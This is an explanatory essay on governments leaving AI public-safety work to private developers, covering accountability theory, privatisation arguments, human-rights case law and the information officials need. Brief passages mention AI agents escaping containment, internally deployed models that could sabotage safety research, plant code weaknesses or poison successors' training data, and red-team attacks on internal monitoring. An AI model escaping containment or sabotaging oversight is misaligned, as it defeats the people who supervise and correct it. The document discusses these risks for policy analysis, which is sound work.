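# Government reliance on private AI companies for public safety: accountability and visibility into developers

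## What does it mean to subcontract public safety to AI companies?

Subcontracting public safety means leaving a public safety function to a private company. A public safety function is any task meant to protect the population from serious harm, such as judging whether a product is too dangerous to release or warning of a threat. Governments have used contracts and voluntary agreements to hand such tasks to the companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and have also left tasks to them by not acting. For example, if a new AI system might help a stranger break into a hospital's computers, and no official has the legal power to decide whether the public may use it, the company that built it decides.

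The practice takes four forms:

- Developers judge the danger of their own models, a model being the trained program at the core of an AI system. In April 2026 the developer Anthropic decided alone not to release widely Claude Mythos Preview, a model able to find and exploit unknown security flaws, as Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* recounts.
- Developers guard other people. A company whose model finds a flaw in banking software has to choose whom to tell, just as a company that notices a chatbot user planning a shooting has to choose whether to call the police.
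- Private auditors do the checking. In the September accord, a voluntary safety agreement between President Trump and six AI companies, the companies accepted independent audits, according to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.
- Public agencies buy AI to do their own safety work. US border agents use licence plate readers from the company Flock that can follow a car across the whole country, as Froude (2026) describes in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*.

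Companies' self-assessment is most developed in their written frameworks, which say what they will do if a model turns out to be dangerous. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts, compares the frameworks of twelve companies. Meta's ruled out releasing a model in its "high" risk tier and called for a halt to development in the "critical" tier. Nvidia scored its models from one to five and sent those that scored five to an independent committee. The report gives Nvidia's own ethics committee as an example of such a committee. Nvidia also writes the scale, runs the tests and interprets the results. The report found that AI companies' frameworks typically lack the explicit numerical limits on risk that are usual in aviation and nuclear power.

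### Principals and agents

In *Accountability*, the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron (2014) describes a principal who empowers an agent to do something she lacks the skills or time to do herself. His example is a house buyer and her estate agent. A ministry with few people able to test an AI model is in much the same position as the buyer, and there is nothing improper about it seeking help. But the agent soon knows far more about the work than the supervising principal does, a problem economists call information asymmetry.

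A town might pay a laboratory to test its drinking water every week and receive certificates without watching the tests. If contamination occurs at random in one week out of a hundred, and people fall ill whenever the laboratory misses it, a laboratory that signed the certificates without testing anything would still have about a 59 per cent chance (0.99 to the power of 52) of getting through a year without an illness. If contamination occurs in one week out of a thousand, the chance rises to 95 per cent. The rarer the harm, the less the town can learn about the laboratory from a clean record, and it can learn from a bad record only after people are sick.

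The town can protect itself against skipped tests, but doing so costs money. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) summarises the classic analysis by the economists Jensen and Meckling, who in 1976 divided the cost of delegation into three parts. The town can hire a second laboratory for spot checks, which is a monitoring cost. The first laboratory can put up a deposit that it forfeits if a spot check finds it skipped a test, which is a bonding cost. Some skipped tests will still go undetected, and the damage they do is the residual loss. The same work uses the economist Holmström's term "hidden action" for the town's underlying problem, which is that a principal sees outcomes but not the conduct that produced them.

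The problem is harder with AI because the harms that worry governments most are rare or have never happened, so a year without one is very weak evidence that a developer's safety work is good.

Waldron puts the burden of keeping the client informed on the agent. An estate agent, for example, may not tell his client to find out for herself what he has been doing. He owes her an account on demand, as far as possible in a form she can understand, even if she has every confidence in him. This demanding standard fits some kinds of AI subcontracting better than others. A company that sells a system to a police force has agreed to work for someone, but a developer that tests its own model because no official does has not, and can truthfully say that it was never the state's agent. Any duty it has to explain itself must come from law or from a promise.

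### Why the knowledge sits inside a few companies

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes these models as a subset of foundation models, which take large amounts of data and computing power to produce and can serve many purposes. Few companies can afford this. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, counted roughly five frontier labs. A proposal from the Carnegie Endowment (2025) would therefore regulate the large developers themselves rather than particular models, on the ground that regulation should first help policymakers and the public learn what the risks are.

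Once a model is on sale, users, researchers, journalists and competitors can all examine it. They can't do this during internal deployment, when a developer uses a model inside the company, often before or without public release. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) explains why this matters for safety. Staff often work with "helpful-only" versions of a model, which developers build to comply with any request. An internal model may also have access that no customer's model gets, such as the ability to read the company's private code, write experimental code and start training other models. The most capable systems can therefore be running with the fewest safeguards inside the company, where regulators have the least visibility.

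Kwon and Casper compare this with two older industries. The US nuclear regulator keeps inspectors on site with live access to monitoring data, and drug companies must send the Food and Drug Administration their trial plans before testing and their results as they come. When AI is used inside a company, the company mostly chooses whether to share information about it. They also point to a circularity in the law as it stood at the start of 2026. A regulator must know that a system exists before it can ask about it, but often it could find out only if it already had the power to ask. The bill before the US Congress that they examined would let officials demand code and model weights (the numbers that encode what a model has learned), but the officials would first have to know which company to investigate.

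Developers concede much of this. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI wrote that policymakers have "limited visibility" into how far AI is already speeding up its own development. Governments mainly lack knowledge of the models. The same document is a reminder that they do hold classified intelligence and expertise in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear defence that no company can replicate, and a developer may badly need both to judge whether its model could help build a weapon.

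### Accountability, and where it breaks

Holding a company to account requires more than knowing what it does. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the public administration scholar Mark Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a parliament, court, audit office or journalist. The actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may then face consequences, from a fine to a ruined reputation.

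Publishing information does not satisfy the definition, because the publisher need not answer questions from anyone in particular. Consequences must be possible, but the forum need not impose them in every case or impose them itself. An audit office, for example, can expose waste and leave parliament to act. The obligation to explain can be informal or self-imposed, as in the voluntary audits Bovens cites, so an AI company's promise does not fail the test merely because it is voluntary. The forum also need not be the actor's principal, since courts judge people who never worked for them. A legislature can therefore make a developer answerable even if the developer was never the state's agent.

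Unlike Bovens, Waldron thinks an agent owes the principal an account even when it faces no sanction, simply because it is doing the principal's business. Bovens's version is the better guide for public safety, because a company under commercial pressure has little reason to change its behavior if its account can't lead to consequences.

In a democracy, voters delegate power to representatives, who delegate to ministers, who delegate to officials. Each answers to whoever delegated to them, and so ultimately to voters. Subcontracting adds a company at the bottom of this chain. If officials cannot get an answer from the company, ministers have none to give parliament, and voters have nothing to judge. The result may be an accountability gap, in which harm occurs and nobody can be made to explain it or bear the consequences.

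Accountability fails at a different point in each form of subcontracting, though the failures overlap. Where developers judge their own models, there is no independent judgment. The companies publish frameworks and test results, and laws in California and New York require the largest to disclose more, but according to Just Security neither state's law lets a regulator halt a release or demand a particular safeguard. OpenAI's blueprint would make a government evaluation compulsory for the most capable models but still leave the decision to release with the developer. That is in tension with the same document's statement that governments, not companies acting alone, must ultimately determine the rules.

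When AI developers are responsible for protecting the public, they often aren't asked to explain their decisions, because a parliament cannot ask about a warning it never knew the company had. If a developer notices someone preparing an attack and keeps quiet, and no law required a report, it may not have to explain itself until the attack takes place. After a run of incidents in which AI agents escaped their containment, Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, said that voluntary company reports had "proven insufficient" and called for compulsory reporting with powers to investigate.

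A private auditor can demand explanations from a developer and reach a verdict, but it usually cannot impose consequences. Even supporters of private oversight accept this. Fathom's *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance* argues that the findings of private oversight carry no consequences without liability rules, which only public authority can supply. To create a consequence, Ball (2025), then a fellow at Fathom, proposed that government authorise private certifiers and that developers who opt in receive protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse. Fear of losing that protection would then have to motivate developers as fear of being sued does now, so the scheme would depend heavily on the certifier's willingness to withdraw a certificate.

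Purchase by a public agency looks safest because the agency already answers to courts, legislators and inspectors. But officials who can explain why the agency bought a system may be unable to explain why it picked out one person and not another. Froude, an analyst at the advocacy group Democracy Forward, argues that the US Department of Homeland Security makes this worse by declining to class its AI tools as high-risk on the ground that a human reviews their output, although federal policy calls for strong disclosure about systems that drive decisions on rights and safety. Bovens calls the broader issue the problem of many hands: when several people or bodies contribute to a result, a forum such as a court or legislature struggles to establish who answers for what. When an agency buys a system, the contributors include the vendor's engineers, who may never appear before the forum.

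### A short chronology

- November 2023: Britain and the United States announce the first government bodies for testing AI models, forerunners of UK AISI (the AI Security Institute) and CAISI (the Center for AI Standards and Innovation), around the Bletchley summit, where governments also commission the series that produced the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.
- September 2024: California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoes SB 1047, a bill that would have required safety evaluations and a "kill switch".
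- January 2025: President Trump rescinds President Biden's 2023 order, which had made developers report on their largest training runs.
- 2 August 2025: the European Union's duties for makers of general-purpose AI models take effect.
- 29 September 2025: Newsom signs SB 53, a narrower law on disclosure and incident reporting.
- December 2025: New York's RAISE Act, a similar law, receives the governor's signature, with effect from January 2027.
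- April 2026: Anthropic withholds Claude Mythos Preview from general release.
- Early June 2026: Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reports on an executive order that gives government no power to approve or block a launch.
- 29 September 2026: six companies sign the September accord, whose commitments Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, describe as voluntary.
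- 4 October 2026: Trump announces the Super Intelligence Force (SI Force), a White House task force on AI, as Ruberry (2026) reports in *Trump unveils AI task force*.
- Mid-October 2026: the SI Force starts work and tells developers to report incidents, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.
- 3 December 2026: the SI Force and the six companies agree that each company will hire an external auditor by 31 December and have minimum internal standards for safety controls by 31 January 2027, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

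## Can a state delegate its duty to protect citizens?

The claim that a state cannot hand over its duty to protect people is older than AI. Lawyers and philosophers worked it out in disputes over private prisons and hired soldiers, and politicians have since carried it into AI policy. Applied to AI, the argument has five premises:

1. A state owes the people living under it protection from serious harm, including harm that private parties cause.
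2. AI companies now carry out public safety functions on which that protection partly depends.
3. A state that leaves such a function to a company still owes people the protection.
4. The state can meet that duty only if it can learn how the company is doing the work and can step in when the work is bad.
5. Governments can do little of either with frontier developers.

The conclusion is that governments are failing in their duty to protect citizens, and must either gain visibility into AI developers and power over them or do the public safety work themselves.

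The claim that a state cannot delegate its duty to protect citizens has a weak form and a strong form. In the weak form, a company may do the work, but the state remains responsible for it. Some philosophers defend the strong form, in which only public officials may do certain work, and something is wrong even when a private company does it perfectly. Suppose a government could watch every test an AI developer ran and stop any launch. That would be enough under the weak form, but under the strong form the government might still have to take over the testing.

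People disagree about what the state owes its citizens and whether it can meet that obligation through a private company. Few dispute that AI companies do public safety work or that officials see little of it.

### Does a state owe its people protection?

A state's duty to protect its citizens has its firmest legal basis in European human rights law. In *Osman v United Kingdom* (1998), a London family complained that the police had failed to act on warnings about a teacher obsessed with one of his pupils. The teacher eventually shot and wounded the boy and killed his father. The European Court of Human Rights held that the right to life can require a state to protect people from a private attacker, an example of what lawyers call a positive obligation. A state breaches this obligation if the authorities knew, or ought to have known, of a real and immediate risk to the life of an identified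 person and did not take reasonable steps within their powers. The court added that the duty must not place an impossible or disproportionate burden on the authorities. The family lost its right-to-life claim because it could not show that the police knew, or ought to have known, of such a risk.

The *Osman* test fits a case where a chatbot user names a victim, but it fits poorly where a model might help an unknown person attack an unknown city in two years' time. *Öneryıldız v Turkey* (2004) is closer to the second case. Methane exploded at a rubbish tip in Istanbul and killed 39 people who lived beside it, two years after experts had warned the authorities of the danger. The court found against Turkey and held that states must have laws and supervision in place for dangerous activities that may threaten life, whether public or private bodies carry them out. A court would still have to decide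 whether training a powerful AI model is such an activity.

American constitutional law, by contrast, generally does not require government to protect people from one another. Joshua DeShaney was four when his father beat him so badly that he suffered permanent brain damage. County social workers in Wisconsin had noted signs of abuse over many months but left him in the home. In *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989), the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that the county had not violated the Constitution, because the due process clause limits only what government itself may do to people. A duty to protect does arise when the state has taken someone into custody, and legislatures can create wider duties by statute.

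In the United States, the claim that the state owes people protection from dangerous AI is therefore a political one. No general constitutional right supports it, so voters and legislators have to enforce it. The claim is an old one, since Hobbes justified government on the grounds that life without it would be a war of everyone against everyone.

### Is some work for officials alone?

The legal scholars Avihay Dorfman and Alon Harel have defended the strong claim for more than a decade. In *Reclaiming the Public* (2024), they begin by conceding that private parties have done many public jobs: the East India Company held sovereign powers, privateers captured enemy merchant ships, and for-profit firms fought fires in the United States. They also do not argue that officials do the work better, since an argument based on performance would be open to revision whenever a contractor improved.

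Dorfman and Harel rely instead on a distinction between acting for people and acting in their name. A charity that feeds the hungry acts for them. An official acts in the citizens' name when the official's decisions reflect the citizens' outlook, so that they count as authors of those decisions and share responsibility for them. Without institutions whose officials act in their name, people would only be beneficiaries of the rules they live under, and Dorfman and Harel think beneficiaries are not free, however good the rules are.

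Dorfman and Harel argue that even a conscientious company can't act in the citizens' name, because the state's instructions always leave gaps, and a contractor fills them using its own judgment. According to Alexander Volokh, a law professor at Emory University and a persistent critic, their theory requires officials to work out together what the public interest demands, and elected politicians to be able to step in and change how those officials work (*What's (Fundamentally) Wrong with Privatization?*, 2026).

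Dorfman and Harel (2012) argue in *The Case Against Privatization* that some goods lose their value when a private party provides them, because a private party may conform to the state's order, but this does not count as executing it. One of their two main examples is punishment. A prison sentence expresses the community's condemnation, and a company has no standing to condemn anyone on the community's behalf. The other is war fought in the national interest.

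Testing an AI model looks very different from punishing someone. Measuring whether a model can help make a pathogen condemns nobody, and the soundness of the measurement doesn't depend on who takes it. Deciding how much danger the whole population should bear is closer to Dorfman and Harel's concern, because they want people to have a controlling influence over decisions that concern the general interest. Their theory therefore gives a government more reason to decide for itself whether a model is released than to run the tests itself. They do not draw this conclusion. Their book's discussion of AI is about whether machines may set policy and make laws.

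In *The Privatized State* (2020), the political philosopher Chiara Cordelli applies the strong claim more widely. She starts from Kant's idea that people are unfree when their rights depend on another private person's will, even a kind one. A democratic state solves this problem by settling rights through a will that everyone shares in. Privatisation brings the problem back, because contractors with wide discretion end up deciding what people are due.

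One of Cordelli's examples is WorkOpts, a firm that delivered welfare services under contract to American states. The contracts required it to serve 1,200 people a year and place at least a tenth of them in jobs, while its parent company required a profit of 8 per cent. Caseworkers had far less time for each person as a result, though the firm formally met its contractual standards. Cordelli objects that its managers interpreted the contract in light of a profit target, which is no reason at all from the public's point of view, and so did not act in the public's name. A developer is under similar pressure when it interprets its safety framework while a rival prepares a launch, and it also wrote the framework.

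Cordelli does not condemn every contract, but in a 2024 reply to critics describes harms that grow with scale. The more work a government contracts out, the more it depends on the firms that do it, and those firms can threaten to take their money abroad. Better salaries draw its staff into the private sector. It loses the knowledge it needs to choose a competent contractor or enforce a contract, and citizens who seldom deal with their own government stop watching it. Anyone who judges contracts one at a time will miss these harms. The philosopher Joseph Heath favours judging cases on their merits, and writes in *debating privatization* that some privatisations since the 1980s were good, some bad and many in between. Cordelli's point about scale does not depend on Kant. It is a prediction about what happens to governments, and it supports the weak claim at least as well as the strong one.

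Paul Verkuil, an American administrative lawyer, raised a similar concern based on the US Constitution. He wrote *Outsourcing Sovereignty* (2007) after private guards had carried weapons in Iraq and contractors had taken on much of the response to Hurricane Katrina. He argued that the Constitution gives significant public authority to officers appointed under its rules, and that Congress has let presidents delegate their powers to other officials but not to companies. Verkuil accepted that contractors may do much of the government's work, but he objected to their making policy and to a civil service too small to supervise them.

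The Supreme Court of Israel came very close to adopting the strong claim. In 2009 it struck down, by eight votes to one, a statute that allowed a company to run a prison. The judges assumed for the sake of argument that inmates would be no worse off there than in a state prison. They still found that transferring power to "a private concessionaire that is a profit-making enterprise" violated the inmates' liberty and dignity (quoted in Volokh, 2012, *Privatization and the Elusive Employee-Contractor Distinction*). The ruling applies to AI only by analogy, because a developer testing its own model does not hold people by force as a prison company does.

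### Employees work under contract too

Volokh thinks this line of argument rests on a mistake about what a state is. In the 2012 article, Volokh describes the state as a network of relationships. It can act only through people who start out as private persons, and in a free society it generally has to pay them. Some sign an employment contract and become officials, while others sign a contract for services. Both groups have private purposes and some freedom to pursue them at the public's expense. Which arrangement works better in a given case is an empirical question.

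On this view, the Israeli judges compared an ideal official with a stereotype of a company. A prison firm run by former prison officers may care a good deal about doing the job well, and some officials care only about their pay. *Bureaucratic discretion, legitimacy, and substantive justice*, a review of Cordelli's book, makes the related argument that policymaking by civil servants faces problems of legitimacy much like those she finds in contracting.

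Volokh also argues that Dorfman and Harel's exceptions undermine their position. They accept independent election commissions, although politicians cannot direct them, and they do not object to juries, which also answer to no politician. Volokh asks why the public may shield a commission from politicians in the general interest but may not do the same for a contractor. Dorfman and Harel reply that a commission holds a mandate that the public may withdraw, whereas a contractor holds a right against the public. Volokh answers that a government can write a contract that lets it intervene whenever it likes and cancel without penalty. Cancelling might even be easier than getting a legislature to amend the commission's statute.

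Volokh ends with an imaginary company called Rent-a-Bureaucrat, which trains civil servants cheaply and leases them to government agencies. They wear the agency's uniform and obey its managers, while the company's shareholders collect the profit. These workers seem to meet every condition that Dorfman, Harel and Cordelli set. Dorfman and Harel allow that a private firm's employees could in principle count as public officials, though they call the case "fantastic". Cordelli says that such a firm would no longer be private in the sense that matters. Volokh takes both answers as a concession that the real objection is to badly designed contracts.

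Volokh is largely right about that, so the strong claim needs qualifying. But his argument depends on the terms of the contract. He accepts that the benefits of privatisation require significant investment in monitoring, and his model government keeps the power to intervene and to dismiss the firm. Frontier developers that test their own models have usually signed no such contract, so the government has nothing to cancel. A rival firm could not take over the testing either, because only the developer has access to the model. The government Volokh describes would insist on the same visibility and power that the weak claim requires.

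### Where American law draws the line

American courts let government use private bodies as long as officials make the final decision. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a statute that let the larger coal producers and the miners' representatives agree on hours and wages that bound the rest of the industry. The justices called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form" because it gave private persons power over competitors whose interests might conflict with theirs. Four years later, in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins*, the court upheld a revised scheme in which boards of coal producers proposed prices and a federal commission could approve, reject or change them.

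The justices followed the same principle in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). The Federal Communications Commission makes telecommunications companies pay into a fund that subsidises service for poor and rural customers. A private non-profit company prepares the projections that the commission uses to set the charge, and the rules treat these figures as approved if the commission does nothing for fourteen days. Challengers said that the company was in effect setting a tax. The court upheld the scheme by six votes to three, reasoning that the company only advises and the commission decides.

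These cases do not apply to a developer that clears its own model for release, because it imposes no rule on anyone else. They matter more for proposals to put private certifiers in charge of AI safety. A federal scheme in which certifiers set standards with legal force would probably need an agency with the power to overrule them. *Consumers' Research* suggests that courts might accept such a scheme even if the agency seldom used that power, but a safety regulator that approved figures simply by not objecting would give the public very little protection.

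A different rule applies to government contracting. The Federal Activities Inventory Reform Act of 1998 defines an inherently governmental function as one so closely tied to the public interest that federal employees must perform it. This includes executing federal law in ways that significantly affect private persons' life, liberty or property, but normally excludes gathering information for officials or advising them. An agency could therefore hire a company to test AI models, but could hardly hire one to exercise a legal power to ban them. The rule has a large gap because it applies only to work that the government has taken on. Where no agency has the power to keep a dangerous model off the market, the rule doesn't stop the developer from deciding alone whether to release it.

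### Responsibility that stays with the state

The clearest legal statement of the weak claim is in *Costello-Roberts v United Kingdom* (1993). The headmaster of a private boarding school in England had hit a seven-year-old boy three times with a gym shoe, and the British government denied responsibility for discipline in a private school. The European Court of Human Rights rejected that position, holding that a state cannot absolve itself of responsibility by delegating its obligations to private bodies or individuals. It then found, by five votes to four, that the punishment was not severe enough to count as degrading treatment.

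The court found Ireland in breach of this principle in *O'Keeffe v Ireland* (2014), though it had not held Britain liable for the beating in *Costello-Roberts* or the shooting in *Osman*. Ireland paid for its primary schools but left most of their management to the Catholic Church. In 1973 the principal of one school sexually abused Louise O'Keeffe, a young pupil. Two years earlier, a parent had complained about him to the priest who managed the school, but the complaint never reached the state. The court still held Ireland responsible because the state had built a system that steered complaints towards church managers and had no effective way of hearing about abuse itself.

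*O'Keeffe* supports the premise that a duty to protect requires visibility. A government cannot plead ignorance if it set up a system in which reports of problems go no further than the private body. The parallel with AI is imperfect. Ireland had a recognised duty to provide primary education, the victims were young children, and the authorities already knew from prosecutions that adults abused children. Officials have far less evidence for estimating the chance that a particular AI model will cause a disaster. Still, a government repeats Ireland's mistake if it relies on developers to notice danger but sets up no way to hear about it.

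American law reaches part of the same result through different reasoning. Courts treat running a prison as a traditionally exclusive public function, as Volokh explains, so inmates of private prisons have the same constitutional rights as inmates of public ones. Evaluating software has not traditionally been an exclusive public function, so developers do not take on the government's constitutional duties by testing their own models.

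Delegation can make it easier for a victim to find someone to sue. Reason Foundation's *Sasha Volokh Reviews SCOTUS Decisions on Government vs. Contractor Immunity* points out that American governments generally enjoy immunity when they injure people, whereas a private operator that takes over a function entirely will generally have to pay damages for its negligence. This is relevant to suits against companies that sell AI to public agencies, and it suggests that accountability does not always shrink when the state contracts work out. But damages come after the injury, so a family that wins compensation from the company may still have had no protection from the state.

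### The argument reaches AI policy

Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, argued in a speech at the Royal Society on 26 October 2023 that the country should not rely on AI companies "marking their own homework" (Sunak, 2023, *Prime Minister's speech on AI*). He said that the only organisations testing the safety of AI were those developing it, that they had an incentive to build the best models quickest, and that even they did not always understand what their models might become able to do. He said that only governments could properly assess risks to national security, and that "only nation states have the power and legitimacy to keep their people safe".

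Sunak gives reasons for both versions of the claim. A state's power and access to secrets are practical advantages that a better-equipped company might in theory match. Legitimacy is the kind of reason Dorfman and Harel give, and a company could not gain it by becoming more skilled.

Sunak's remedy was much narrower than his premises. Britain would not "rush to regulate", partly because it could not write sensible laws for something it did not yet fully understand. It had put £100 million into a taskforce and would now set up a public institute, the forerunner of UK AISI, to examine new models. Sunak said the companies had already "trusted" Britain with privileged access. Because this access was voluntary, it gave the state some visibility but no power to compel anyone, which meets only part of what the weak claim requires. Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute also disputed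 Sunak's reason for not rushing. In Oxford Sparks' *Oxford AI experts respond to PM Rishi Sunak speech* (2023), he called it overly bleak to say that nobody understood AI, since much research already explained how the technology works and mapped its social and ethical risks.

By the middle of 2025, Californian legislators were considering a bill, SB 813, that would have let the state's attorney general license private certifiers of the kind Ball proposed, with similar protection from lawsuits for developers that complied. The policy researcher Anton Leicht opposed relying on such certifiers in The Dispatch's *Don't Outsource AI Governance Just Yet* (2025). He compared them to the credit-rating agencies that approved risky loans before the crash of 2008. His main worry was that officials with no need to understand AI would lose touch with it. Cordelli predicts the same loss of capacity in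 another setting.

Leicht also doubted that the threat of lawsuits would restrain people who believe their next model will be a turning point in human history. Sometimes the harm could be prevented only by blocking a launch, and a private overseer has no legal power to do that. He would accept private oversight if public capacity grew alongside it, so he defends only the weak claim.

In March 2026, Gabriela Ramos, a former senior UNESCO official, wrote in *Big Tech shouldn't be writing the rules for AI* that democratic societies cannot outsource the defence of their values to private companies. She was responding to a dispute in which the company was more cautious than the government. Anthropic had insisted on safeguards against the use of its technology for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, and the US defence department had responded by designating it a "supply-chain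 risk", a label it usually keeps for foreign entities. Ramos concluded that when a company has to insist on basic ethical limits, public institutions have already failed.

A month later, Anthropic decided to hold back Claude Mythos Preview. An article in Just Security applied the argument to that decision, saying that people had reason to feel relieved but had no protection, because another company with the same model could have released it. The article called for a regulator with the power to test models before release and pause a launch if the danger crossed a preset limit. It also observed that a government that declines to regulate the leading AI companies still needs them.

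### Is failing to regulate a form of delegation?

The obvious reply to Just Security is that the American government never delegated anything to Anthropic. A Jotwell review of Dorfman and Harel's articles defines privatisation as private parties coming to provide something that the state typically supplied, and no state had ever typically supplied the safety testing of AI models. Volokh likewise notes that people don't usually call it privatisation when government withdraws from an activity and leaves it to private individuals. If every unregulated risk counted as delegated, the word would cover most of human life.

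The objection succeeds against the strong claim, whose defenders ask who performs the state's acts. A developer deciding whether to sell its own product is not performing one. The objection does much less harm to the weak claim, because the duty in *Osman* and *Öneryıldız* does not depend on delegation. Turkey had to control a dangerous site because people might die there, whoever ran it. A state that owes protection from a hazard owes it whether the state gave the hazard to a company or the company already had it.

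A government's moral responsibility still depends partly on what it knows and says. A government that has never heard of a hazard has not delegated anything, but one that studies the hazard, says publicly that only states can deal with it, and then leaves the critical decision to a company has made a choice and should answer for it. The case is stronger if the government cites the company's promises as its reason for not passing a law, because it is then substituting the company's work for its own. It is fair to call this "subcontracting", even without a contract. In the United States, *DeShaney* means that such a choice will rarely be unconstitutional, so Americans must seek accountability through Congress or elections.

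### Expertise, competence and abuse

Every modern state relies on private expertise, such as when it hires engineers to inspect bridges or buys vaccines it could not make. Under the weak claim, this is acceptable as long as officials can question the experts and act against their advice. But Cordelli thinks that a government unable to do a job will probably be unable to supervise it. Volokh answers that anyone can tell whether house painters have done well without being able to paint. Volokh adds that Cordelli makes a similar point when she defends her own proposal to put randomly chosen citizens on the boards of public agencies. She says that a citizen may see that a history syllabus is biased without being able to write a better one.

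The comparison with painting is weakest for the most serious dangers. A householder can check a painter's work by looking at the wall, but an official who receives a report that a model cannot help anyone build a biological weapon has no similarly easy way to check it, and the absence of an attack so far proves little. To judge whether the report is sound, someone on the government's side has to know how such tests go wrong, and may have to run one. Supervising AI companies therefore takes more skill in the work itself than supervising painters does, although not as much as building a frontier model.

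If officials lack that skill, a law ordering them to supervise may achieve nothing, or may produce bad decisions with official backing. This is a serious concern about timing, but it does not cancel the duty, because the state can acquire skill. Dorfman and Harel note that the US federal government had at most about 4,000 civilian employees around 1800 and has nearly 2 million today, not counting postal workers, and that lack of competence may help explain why early governments left so much to private parties. Under *Osman*, a state need not do the impossible, but it must do what is reasonable within its powers. Any rich country can hire testers and require developers to report. Cordelli's warning about salaries implies that hiring will be expensive, but The Dispatch article gives a reason not to wait, since leaving the work to others will make officials even less competent.

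The hardest objection is that governments may abuse the control they gain. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic shows that a state can punish a company for refusing to loosen its safeguards, and the power to block a launch would give officials another way to do so. This objection is strong against giving a minister unlimited discretion, but weaker against a duty to report, which gives officials information without letting them stop anything, or a power to halt that a court can review. Even Dorfman and Harel, who want politicians to be able to direct officials, accept that the public may be better off if some agencies are insulated from politics. By their test, officials who use public power for private or partisan ends act only in their own name.

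Leaving the power with companies does not remove the risk of abuse either. Anthropic used its discretion cautiously in both episodes in 2026, but the public had no say in that and would have had none if the company had chosen otherwise. Cordelli argues that most people would choose a democratic government over an enlightened dictator, even if the dictator would make better decisions. The comparison is too generous to governments that are themselves hard to remove or restrain. That difficulty is a good reason for citizens to want legal limits on the officials who supervise AI, but not for leaving the supervision to companies.

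## What does a government need to know about AI developers?

A government that supervises AI companies needs visibility, meaning the ability to learn what a developer is building, using and finding early enough to act on it. If a new model due to launch in June can break into hospital computers, a health ministry that hears about it in March can get software repaired before the launch, but July would be too late. Governments should therefore choose what to ask developers based on the decisions officials may have to make.

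In 2021, Jess Whittlestone and Jack Clark proposed in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* that governments build their own capacity to measure what AI systems can do and how they affect society. Developers still published much of their research, so officials could have learned a lot by reading and testing what was public. By 2023, the leading companies had become more secretive. That year, Markus Anderljung and colleagues argued in *Frontier AI Regulation* for safety standards, rules requiring developers to register with and report to regulators, and powers to enforce both. Companies have since handed much of their research to AI agents, and the most valuable information now concerns unreleased models.

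### Training runs and computing power

Training a frontier model occupies a large part of a company's computers for months. If officials knew in advance when a run would start, they could ask for a risk assessment, book testers, or check the company's security before there is a model to steal. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposed such notice as a first step that might later grow into a requirement for prior approval, which regulators already impose on rocket launches. He also wanted auditors of the largest data centres to receive usage reports, to prevent hidden runs. He describes one technique that sends cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A late response may mean that the chip is being used for an undeclared run, but it doesn't reveal what the chip is computing.

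*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) warns that without such information, a company could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before officials knew it existed. The public record is a poor substitute. Our World in Data reported in December 2026 that about half of the 1,102 "notable" models in a leading database had no figure for training computation, and that many of those without one were the newest leading models.

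How a company divides its computing power matters too, especially if it has promised to slow down. In an example from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), a company at full speed uses about two thirds of its computing power to make models more capable, while one that has slowed uses a fifth for this and half to serve customers. Dean and Larsen propose that companies log every job on their chips, sort the jobs by purpose and publish the shares, perhaps every two weeks, with an outside auditor checking the figures. Executives could still lie, or move work to computers outside the log. Dean and Larsen think their basic method would fail against a company determined to cheat, but that extra measures could hold the error to about 6 per cent.

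### Capabilities and internal deployment

Officials need to know what a model can do so that they can decide whom to warn and how soon. Often the most useful fact is how much more capable a developer's internal models are than the ones it sells, because hospitals and banks can only prepare for attacks they know about.

The gap between a developer's internal and released models can be large. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives scores from Anthropic's own version of an index that combines many tests. The strongest model in use inside the company in November 2026 scored 186.3, and the strongest one it had released scored 179.4. Anyone who judged Anthropic by its released models would have underestimated its strongest internal model by 6.9 points, which is more than the difference between two successive public models, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

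Internal deployment calls for a separate decision on whether a company's protections are good enough for a model that works on its most sensitive systems. If the model has a fault, the damage can spread to later models. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes how a model that pursues unintended goals, or that an intruder has tampered with, could distort safety research, plant weaknesses in code or poison the training data of its successor. A regulator who first examines the successor at its launch may miss the source of the fault, which lies in the earlier model.

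Charnock and colleagues count a model as internally deployed if it does privileged work inside the company, such as AI research, running safety tests or producing training data, even if customers can buy the same model. Earlier definitions covered models that only the developer could use. Their definition seems better for a regulator, because selling a model does not make it safer to put in charge of a training run.

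### Safeguards and the security of model weights

Two companies with equally capable models can pose very different risks if their protections differ. To decide whether a dangerous model may stay in use, and under what limits, an official has to know what protections are in place and whether anyone has tried to defeat them. A company's statement that it monitors its agents is weak evidence, and a list of safeguards is far less informative than a record of attempts to defeat them. For example, Charnock and colleagues report that David Rein of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities.

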